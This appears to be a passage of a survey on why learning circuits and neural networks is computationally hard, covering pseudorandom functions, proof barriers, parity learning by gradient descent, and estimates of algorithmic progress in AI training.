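According to Servedio, Valiant's 1984 paper pointed out that pseudorandom functions are impossible to learn efficiently. Suppose a learner trains on answers from a black box containing either a pseudorandom function or a truly random one, and then predicts the box's answers on fresh inputs. If the function is truly random, the learner is right only about half the time, because the answers it has not seen are coin flips. A learner that did better on pseudorandom functions could therefore be used to tell the two apart, which is supposed to be infeasible.

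The argument applies to predictors of any form, even if the inputs are uniformly random, all the labels are correct and the learner can request the label of any input. An agnostic learner must also handle the case where every label is correct, so the same bound applies. With a 128-bit key, about 930 examples are enough for 90% accuracy, but trying every key at a billion per second would take 10^22 years.

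Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Assuming that such functions exist is weaker than assuming that public-key encryption exists, which many of the earlier bounds rely on. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold proved that even simple circuits, with five layers of majority gates, can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring certain integers is hard.

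The running time that the argument rules out depends on the best attack and on the number of gates the function needs. If the generator uses about k gates and the inputs have k bits, the tree construction uses about k² gates. The table ignores polynomial factors in the running time.

| Time for the best attack on a k-bit key | Gates s | Learning time ruled out | Smallest γ still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
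| More than any polynomial in k | Any polynomial in k | Any polynomial in s | Tends to 0 |
| 2^√k | k² | Below 2^(s^(1/4)) | About 1/(s^(3/4) log s) |
| 2^Ω(k) | k² | Below 2^Ω(√s) | About 1/(√s log s) |
| 2^Ω(k) | Proportional to k | Below 2^Ω(s) | About 1/log s |

This method cannot improve on the last row, because memorising takes only about 2^s steps. Pseudorandom functions can therefore show that learning circuits takes exponential time, but not that γ stays above a positive constant when data are unlimited.

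### The barrier to using NP-hardness

The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and theorists have long wanted to prove that learning is hard assuming only P ≠ NP. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao explain why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to work for improper learners.

Such a proof would translate a formula into a sampler, a small circuit that turns random bits r into an input x and a label y. If the formula is satisfiable, some circuit of modest size predicts the labels, and otherwise none does. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm given x can usually find random bits that make the sampler output x. Running the sampler on those bits also produces a label, which is correct whenever a rule fits the data.

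This procedure is a good predictor, and an improper learner may output it, so it can take the learner's place in the reduction. That makes satisfiability easy on average. So a proof of this kind would also show that if some NP problem is hard on average, one-way functions exist. Nobody knows how to prove this implication, and a proof would be a major advance in cryptography.

Applebaum and colleagues obtain this consequence for reductions that call the learner in a constant number of rounds. The simplest reductions, which turn each formula into one learning problem, would have a stronger consequence. They would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, to its second level, which few theorists believe happens. Both results extend to agnostic learning. They don't cover reductions that call the learner in many rounds, with each call depending on earlier outputs.

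The barrier limits methods of proof and is not evidence that circuits are easy to learn. Goldberg and Kabanets (2025), in *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning*, also point out that the argument about one-way functions requires a single reduction that works for every polynomial bound on the size of the learner's output. The argument would not apply to a proof that used a different reduction for each polynomial.

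### Hardness when examples are scarce

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the barrier by limiting the number of examples. Its class has one rule for each formula φ. Each input is a pair of a formula and a position i. If the formula is φ, the rule outputs the i-th bit of a satisfying assignment of φ, encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise it outputs 0.

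A learner with unlimited time needs only one example that includes φ, because it can then solve φ and predict everything else. With a number of examples proportional to the number of variables n, the learner does not need to search for a solution, because it has seen most of the encoded solution and can use the code to recover the rest.

A fast learner that needed only b examples could be used to solve satisfiability. Given a formula φ, we don't know the examples' labels, so we run the learner on all 2^b possible labelings. With the correct labeling, the learner's predictions give a solution, which is easy to check. If b is of order log n, there are only polynomially many labelings to try. So unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner of any form can learn from O(log n) examples, although a constant number contains enough information.

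This was the first NP-hardness result for improper learners on a class of small circuits. It proves a trade-off between data and time, since the same class is easy to learn with more examples. In a sharper version, learners with slightly too few examples need exponential time. That version relied on a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and lost that support in October 2026.

### Encrypting a message with a puzzle

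Goldberg and Kabanets connect the general problem to witness encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a bit using a puzzle. Anyone who knows a solution can decrypt the bit, but if the puzzle has no solution, no efficient algorithm can.

Witness encryption gives a reduction from satisfiability to learning. We encrypt random bits under a formula, so that anyone with a satisfying assignment can decrypt them, and use the ciphertexts as inputs and the bits as labels. If the formula is satisfiable, a small circuit with a satisfying assignment built in predicts every label. If it is unsatisfiable, no efficient predictor does better than guessing. Conversely, a suitable reduction from satisfiability to learning gives a witness encryption scheme. The sender draws an example and sends its input, along with the secret bit masked by its label. A receiver with a satisfying assignment can construct a circuit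 that predicts the label, and then use the label to unmask the bit.

Goldberg and Kabanets prove that the NP-hardness of improper agnostic learning is equivalent to the existence of witness encryption, for reductions that turn each solution into a circuit fitting the data. Cryptographers have candidate constructions of witness encryption, which is evidence that improper agnostic learning is NP-hard. In *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) extend the conclusion to data in which every possible input can occur. They assume that secure program obfuscation exists and that no proof system for logical tautologies is close to optimal. They prove that a reduction exists but do not construct it, and they describe a proof without such assumptions as currently out of reach.

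### Finding a short program

More is known if the learner's output must be short. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether some efficient program of length s fits all the data, or no program up to n^(1/(log log n)^c) times as long does noticeably better than guessing, for some constant c. This factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

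The proof uses secret sharing, which splits a bit b into shares for several people so that only certain groups can recover it. For example, if Ann and Bob together, or Carol alone, should be able to recover b, we give Ann a random bit r, Bob the sum r + b modulo 2, and Carol b itself. Each person also has a long random key. In each example, the input contains everyone's shares, each masked with its owner's key, and the label is b. Every example uses a new b and new masks, but the same keys.

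A program that contains Carol's key can unmask Carol's share and predict every label. In general, the shortest accurate program contains the keys of the smallest permitted group. A program that is too short cannot hold enough information about the random keys of any permitted group, so the shares it can unmask reveal nothing about b, however long it runs. For complicated sharing rules, finding even approximately the smallest permitted group is NP-hard.

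Ker-I Ko showed in 1991 that no relativising proof could establish this hardness. A relativising proof is one that stays valid when all programs gain access to the same arbitrary subroutine, and most proofs in complexity theory relativise. Ko's result does not rule out Hirahara's proof, because that proof does not relativise.

Hirahara's result does not overcome the barrier for improper learners. In the construction, whenever a short program exists, the label is a sum modulo 2 of certain input bits. Gaussian elimination therefore quickly finds a rule that predicts the label, and only compressing that rule into a short program is hard. Hirahara observes that raising the allowed factor to 1.01n would resolve another major open problem by proving that NP is hard on average if it is hard in the worst case.

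The same paper covers the problem of finding the smallest circuit that fits given labels for some of the 2^n inputs. When every input is labelled, this is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, which amounts to ERM with clean labels. Goldberg and colleagues still described its NP-hardness as open in June 2026. Goldberg and Kabanets proved that agnostic learning of circuits is NP-hard when the learner may output a circuit larger than the best one by about the same factor as in Hirahara's theorem.

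Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, measure how far such results are from cryptography. They study the length of the shortest program that fits nearly all the data, where ℓ is the amount of advice needed to generate the examples. Estimating this length to within a factor of ℓ^(1−o(1)) is hard on average exactly when some NP problem is, while estimating it to within a large constant times ℓ is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. Closing the small gap between these factors would remove the obstacle behind the barrier for constant-round reductions. But they also show that the NP-hardness result they start from is nearly the best possible, so closing the gap needs a new idea.

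### What a fast learner would prove

Fortnow and Klivans (2006), in *Efficient Learning Algorithms Yield Circuit Lower Bounds*, proved that if a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of circuits from uniformly random inputs and queries, then some function can be computed by a randomised algorithm in exponential time but not by any circuit in the class. They described finding such a function as one of the most challenging open problems in complexity theory, even when the class is neural networks with one hidden layer of threshold units.

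Klivans, Kothari and Oliveira, in *Constructing Hard Functions from Learning Algorithms*, gave a simple proof for exact learners. An exact learner may request the label of any input, or propose a complete rule and receive an input on which the rule is wrong. Suppose a deterministic learner always finishes after fewer than 2^n queries. We simulate it and invent the answers. When it requests a label, we answer 0, unless we have already fixed that label. When it proposes a rule, we choose an input that has not yet come up and declare the rule wrong there. When the learner finishes, at least one input still has no label, and we give that input a label that contradicts the learner's final rule.

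The answers define a function that the learner fails to learn, so the function cannot belong to the class. If the learner takes at most exponential time, so does the simulation. Such a learner would therefore prove that some function computable in exponential time lies outside the class, even if it asked only one question fewer than the number of inputs. Volkovich notes in *On Learning, Lower Bounds and (un)Keeping Promises* that an efficient deterministic exact learner would give a hard function computable in only slightly more than polynomial time.

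These implications help explain why fast learners are hard to find, but they are not evidence that none exist, because most theorists believe the lower bounds that would follow. Pseudorandom functions do provide evidence against a fast learner for general circuits, because theorists believe these functions exist and such a learner would contradict that.

### From lower bounds to learners

The connection also holds in the other direction. Most known proofs that a class of circuits is weak are natural proofs, meaning they contain an efficient test that distinguishes a random function's complete table of outputs from that of any function in the class. Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues turn this test into a learner in *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (2016).

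Let f be the function to learn. A construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson applies f to many overlapping parts of a short random string and lists the results. If f is hard, the list looks random. Here f is easy, so the list is the output table of another easy function, and the test detects that it is not random. Nisan and Wigderson's proof shows how to turn any such test into a circuit that predicts f slightly better than guessing. To get an accurate circuit, the learner applies the method to a harder function built from f, for which it can convert even a slightly better-than-guessing circuit into an accurate circuit for f.

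Carmosino and colleagues used this to learn constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo a prime. Their algorithm, the first known learner for this class, takes quasi-polynomial time. Their method would also turn an efficient algorithm for the Minimum Circuit Size Problem into one that learns general circuits of size s, producing circuits of size polynomial in s.

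The learner chooses its own queries and is accurate only on uniformly random inputs. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (Karchmer, 2023) shows that if natural proofs always led to learning from random examples under every input distribution, standard assumptions in lattice cryptography would be false. Noise is less of an obstacle in principle. According to *Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2017), a sufficiently strong natural proof would give a polynomial-time query learner with error proportional to OPT, but it would have to be much stronger than the proofs used for the 2016 algorithm.

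### How a small gain grows

Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, proved that a learner slightly faster than memorising would imply a much faster one. Suppose a learner with queries handles all polynomial-size circuits on uniform inputs in 2^n/n^ω(1) steps, which is faster than 2^n by a factor larger than any fixed power of n. Its predictions may be only slightly better than guessing. Then, for every ε > 0, another learner reaches high accuracy on circuits of any fixed polynomial size in about 2^(n^ε) steps.

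For n = 100, the original learner might need to improve on 2^100 ≈ 10^30 steps by a factor of n^(log₂n), or about 2 × 10^13. With ε = 1/2, the amplified learner would take on the order of 2^10 steps, ignoring constants and polynomial factors, which would be significant at this size.

The proof uses the slow learner as a test for randomness. The learner succeeds on every small circuit but fails on a random function, because it has time to read only a tiny fraction of the function's table of values and the rest is unpredictable. To learn a function f on n bits, we apply Nisan and Wigderson's construction to f, which produces functions on only n^ε bits. The slow learner takes fewer than 2^(n^ε) steps on each of these, and its success shows that they are not random. The conversion from the natural-proofs argument then gives an accurate circuit for f.

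The theorem also holds for several restricted classes, including formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits. If the slow learner works for circuits of size 2^(n^ε) for some ε > 0, the improved learner learns polynomial-size circuits in quasi-polynomial time.

Oliveira and Santhanam also proved that, if attackers and learners may use a different circuit for each input length, each of these classes either is learnable in subexponential time or contains pseudorandom functions secure against attacks of subexponential size. In this setting, if general circuits can't be learned in subexponential time, they must contain such pseudorandom functions.

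### Hard to find, or the first of many

For general circuits, the amplification theorem is mostly evidence against small gains over memorising. If subexponentially secure cryptography exists, in the sense that some pseudorandom function resists every attack that runs in time less than 2^(k^δ) for some δ > 0, then no learner for all polynomial-size circuits can improve on 2^n time by a factor larger than a fixed power of n.

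The question is more open for weaker classes such as ACC⁰, the constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo any fixed number, including composites such as 6. In 2016, nobody knew whether these circuits could compute pseudorandom functions or whether any learner could do better than memorising for them. Ryan Williams had already found satisfiability algorithms for ACC⁰ that were slightly faster than exhaustive search, and used them to prove a lower bound that had resisted other methods. A learner with a similarly small advantage on ACC⁰ circuits of size 2^(n^ε) would give quasi-polynomial learning for the polynomial-size ones. This implication makes the small advantage look less likely, but it also gives researchers who want quasi-polynomial learning a much easier target.

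Neither conclusion carries over directly to ERM on noisy data. Oliveira and Santhanam's learners choose their own queries, and their theorem requires a gain over 2^n, not over the number of circuits. With 100 input bits and 1,000 gates, a quadratic speed-up over enumeration would reduce 2^10,000 steps to 2^5,000. That is still far slower than memorising the function, which takes about 2^100 steps, so the theorem would not amplify the speed-up. A learner limited to a few million random examples could therefore gain a quadratic speed-up without breaking cryptography or implying a series of faster algorithms.

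## What the bounds say about training in practice

Companies routinely use gradient descent to train neural networks with billions of weights, without any prior information about the solution. The hardness results seem to forbid this. Neural networks are about as expressive as any class a learner could use, since a network can imitate any circuit of similar size, and fitting even a three-node network to clean data is NP-hard in the worst case.

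The gap between the bounds and practice is enormous when measured by γ. Ten billion 16-bit weights have 2^(160 billion) possible settings, while a very large training run of 10^26 operations is about 2^86 steps. If the run found the best setting, γ would be about 86/(160 billion), or 5 × 10^−10. A critic could reasonably conclude that the theorems describe a difficulty that doesn't arise in practice.

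### Very large networks can fit any labels

Fitting gets easier when the network is big enough. If no two inputs are identical, a network with one hidden unit per training example can fit any labels exactly, and the weights are easy to find.

The method projects the inputs onto a random direction, which gives each a different number, and sorts them by that number. Suppose three inputs project to 1, 2 and 3 and have labels 1, 0 and 1. Three ReLUs with thresholds 0, 1 and 2 each output the amount by which the projection exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it does not. Their outputs are (1, 0, 0) for the first input, (2, 1, 0) for the second and (3, 2, 1) for the third. Fitting the labels in order determines the output weights one at a time, as 1, −2 and 2. With m examples in d dimensions, the method takes about m² steps after the projection and uses 2m + d weights.

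Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that networks of this size can fit any labels. They also trained standard image classifiers on 50,000 photographs with random labels, and gradient descent still reached zero training error. Over the next two years, several groups proved that gradient descent fits the training data exactly whenever the number of hidden units is a large enough polynomial in m. In these proofs the weights barely move from their random starting values, so the problem behaves almost like a convex one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that such theorems may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn useful features.

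None of this contradicts the NP-hardness results. Those reductions encode an instance of a hard problem as the question of whether a small network can fit the data. A large enough network can always fit the data, so knowing that it fits doesn't help solve the instance.

### Why an exact fit is not agnostic learning

An exact fit solves ERM, but the goal of learning is low error on fresh data. If noise changes the middle label in the example from 0 to 1, the output weights become 1, −1 and 0. The fit is still exact, and the procedure cannot detect the wrong label.

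The guarantee for ERM requires every rule's training error to be close to its true error. A class that can produce every labelling of the sample does not meet this requirement, because it contains rules with training error 0 that do no better than guessing on new inputs.

The harm from fitting noisy labels exactly depends on how the fitted rule behaves between the training points. One simple rule that fits exactly copies the label of the nearest training example. If random classification noise flips each label with probability η, and there is enough data that neighbours usually share a true label, this rule errs when either the test label or the copied label is flipped, but not both. This has probability 2η(1 − η). With η = 0.1 that is 18%, compared with an OPT of 10%, and more data will not close the gap.

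In 2020 Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler proved that in linear regression, when the inputs have many directions of small variance, the smallest weights that fit noisy labels exactly can predict almost optimally. These weights absorb the noise in directions that hardly affect new predictions. But the result depends on the input distribution, and Neil Mallinar and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary networks trained to zero error on noisy labels usually have an error on new data between OPT and that of guessing.

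A large network can even fit a sample of a pseudorandom function's outputs in polynomial time, although no efficient learner can predict that function if one-way functions exist. The computational difficulty then appears in the test error, not in the training error.

Large language models are mostly outside this regime. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained", meaning that they train on up to 100 times as much data per weight as would make the best use of training compute. The best ratio is roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, so even at that ratio a model with 16-bit weights has less than one bit of storage per token and cannot memorise its data. Training lowers the loss without reaching zero, and nobody knows how far the result is from the best that the same architecture could achieve.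 The critic's γ of 5 × 10^−10 assumed that training finds the best setting, and there is no evidence that it does.

### Gradient descent on sparse parities

Natural data may also avoid the hard cases. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested gradient descent on a case known to be hard by training networks on parities of k out of n uniformly random bits. The labels in the main experiments were correct, but even then SQ algorithms need on the order of n^k queries to learn these parities.

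Barak and colleagues used inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two, three or four of them relevant. Their 15 main network designs ranged from a single unit with a wave-shaped response to two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units. They combined these with three kinds of random starting weights, three loss functions and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. In every combination, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps. Transformers, and two-layer networks with the minimum number of hidden units, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

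The number of training steps needed to learn a parity of k out of n bits grew roughly as n^O(k), close to the SQ limit. The networks had no built-in information that only a few bits mattered, and a blind search over weights would have taken time exponential in n. Still, training was no faster than enumeration. A program written to search for parities of four bits out of 30 could test all 27,405 of them on 30 examples in about a millisecond. The exponent got worse for larger n, so the experiments support near-optimal scaling only for small problems.

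In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that this drop was not a lucky guess after a long random search, though it looks like one. Random search is most likely to succeed on its earliest attempts, but none of a million runs finished much sooner than usual. The finishing time also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

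A single ReLU whose weights all start at 1, with bits written as +1 and −1, illustrates what happens instead. The slope for each weight measures how strongly the parity, multiplied by that weight's bit, correlates with whether the bits have a positive sum. Multiplying by a relevant bit cancels it and leaves a parity on k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a parity on k + 1 bits. The shorter parity has the larger correlation. With n = 101 and k = 4, the slopes are about 0.0004 in size for the four relevant bits and 0.00001 for the rest. With a hundred million examples, the sampling error is about 0.00007, which is small enough to clearly distinguish the four relevant bits from the others.

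In general, the difference in slopes is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. Random classification noise multiplies every slope by 1 − 2η, which raises the number of examples needed without changing the exponent. With smaller batches, the difference is hard to detect in any one step, but it accumulates over many steps with no visible change in the error rate. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns the parity when the batch size is of order n^k log n. Their proof for batches of any size applies only to a specially designed architecture.

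### Which targets gradient descent learns quickly

A parity on k bits is hard to learn because no smaller set of its bits is correlated with the label, so a learner that has found only some of them predicts no better than chance. Researchers later measured how much partial progress like this helps with other target functions.

One line of work concerns labels of the form g(w·x), where x is Gaussian in d dimensions, w is a hidden direction and g is a fixed function. The information exponent s, introduced by Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath, is the lowest degree of any polynomial in w·x that is correlated with the label. Random starting weights have a correlation of about 1/√d with w, and the pull towards w is proportional to that correlation raised to the power s − 1. Gradient descent that uses each example once therefore needs about d^(s−1) examples when s is at least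 3. With d = 10,000, learning g(z) = z³ − 3z, for which s = 3, takes on the order of 10^8 examples, compared with 10^4 for a function with s = 1, such as a single ReLU.

In 2023, Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz defined the leap of a target that depends on several bits. They write the target as a sum of products of bits. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each product adds one new bit. A network learns x₁ first, which makes the effect of x₂ detectable, and then learns x₂ and x₃ in turn. They conjectured that, on n input bits, gradient descent takes about n^L steps for leap L, or n² if L is 1, and proved versions of this for certain two-layer networks. With 1,000 input bits, a ten-step staircase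 like the second example would take about 10^6 steps, compared with 10^30 for the parity of ten bits.

Both theories at first assumed that training uses each example once. In 2024 Yatin Dandi and colleagues, and separately Jason Lee, Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Denny Wu, showed that using a batch twice can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. The first use of an example shifts the weights by an amount proportional to its label y, so the gradient on the second use contains terms in y². For the label y = z³ − 3z, y² is correlated with z², which lowers the effective exponent from 3 to 2. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained with reuse can learn any fixed polynomial of one hidden direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

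Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Joan Bruna extended this analysis to several hidden directions in 2025. They defined a version of the leap that allows any transformation of the label, and showed that it determines how many examples low-degree polynomial methods need. Since Mao refuted the low-degree conjecture, a lower bound of this type is no longer strong evidence about every efficient algorithm.

Transforming the label does not help with parities. Any function of a two-valued label is a constant plus a multiple of that label, so squaring it gives no new information. Reusing examples can still reduce the number needed. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a fixed sample much smaller than n^k, the networks first memorised it and learned the parity only much later, a delay known as grokking.

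Natural tasks plausibly have small leaps, since letters, words and grammar each help a model predict text before it learns what the text means. They may also have few inputs near the best boundary, as smoothed agnostic learning assumes. But researchers have not measured the leap of a natural dataset, and Barak and colleagues leave open how far real language and programming tasks contain subtasks like parity.

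### How gradient descent can emulate other learners

There are also limits on what one can prove about gradient descent in general. In 2020 Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class from examples, then stochastic gradient descent on some polynomial-size network can too.

Their network is in effect a computer running the other algorithm. Some of its weights serve as memory, and its starting weights encode the program. Each example produces slopes that make the update write the example's bits into memory and carry out the next steps of the program. The emulation tolerates small random errors in the slopes but needs small batches, as does the imitation of Gaussian elimination described earlier.

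The theorem means that SQ bounds cannot limit every method that uses gradient descent, although the designer has to supply the algorithm. The limits that hold for all such methods are those that hold for all efficient algorithms, and most of these limits come from cryptography. Choosing an architecture and its starting weights can amount to choosing a learning algorithm, so a bound for one kind of network may not hold for the kind that replaces it.

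### How fast training has improved

Training has become much more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They used three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, to estimate how capability rises with training compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms, among which they counted better data.

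On their scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) adds 0.168 points, and frontier models gained 0.297 points a year beyond what compute explained. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This factor is very uncertain, with central estimates of 4, 5 or 20 depending on which Llama family is used, and a full range of 1 to 50.

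Other estimates measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the model that reached each capability level with the least compute, and includes gains from training after the main run. Patel and Han trained small models using every combination of yearly public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of about 44-fold.

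| Source | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | About 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms for their compute | About 9× (3× to 40×) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× to 60× |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data | About 1.9× |

Patel and Han warn that small experiments can understate the value of new architectures, many of which matter because they make larger training runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly describes the transformer's advantage over older LSTM networks as growing with scale. Ho and colleagues assume that gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether they vary.

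Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows the main training run and trains a model on feedback about its attempts at tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their losses after the main run were almost identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

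Progress in pretraining has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. Progress in measured capabilities has not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

### Why the theorems give no ceiling

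A bound on learning time could limit this progress only if it applied to the tasks companies train on. The known bounds apply to families of data that contain a graph puzzle, a hidden parity or a cipher. Applying one to predicting text or writing programs would require showing that the task contains such a problem, that the problem is large enough to matter, and that a useful model has to solve it. People cannot break ciphers in their heads, so human-level performance on most tasks presumably does not require breaking them.

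To show how much improvement remains, the bound would also need explicit constants. Ten years of sixfold annual gains would reduce the compute for a task by a factor of about 60 million, but a lower bound of n^Ω(k) steps is unaffected by any constant factor. Even the definite conjecture for sparse noisy parity excludes n^o(k) time but allows n^(0.01k). For training on natural data, there is neither a lower bound with explicit constants nor a measure of how far present methods are above it.

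Moreover, the measured gains come from changing the problem rather than solving a fixed one faster. A theorem about ERM applies to a fixed hypothesis class, distribution and required error. Developers change all three, by filtering the data, redesigning the network or adding a stage of reinforcement learning, and count any route to the same benchmark score as progress. In Patel and Han's experiments, the larger share of the gains came from changing the data, which most of the bounds do not allow.

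For the same reasons, rapid progress is not evidence against the bounds. Searching for a pseudorandom function's 128-bit key would take 10^22 years. If that search also became six times faster every year for twenty years, it would still take about three million years.
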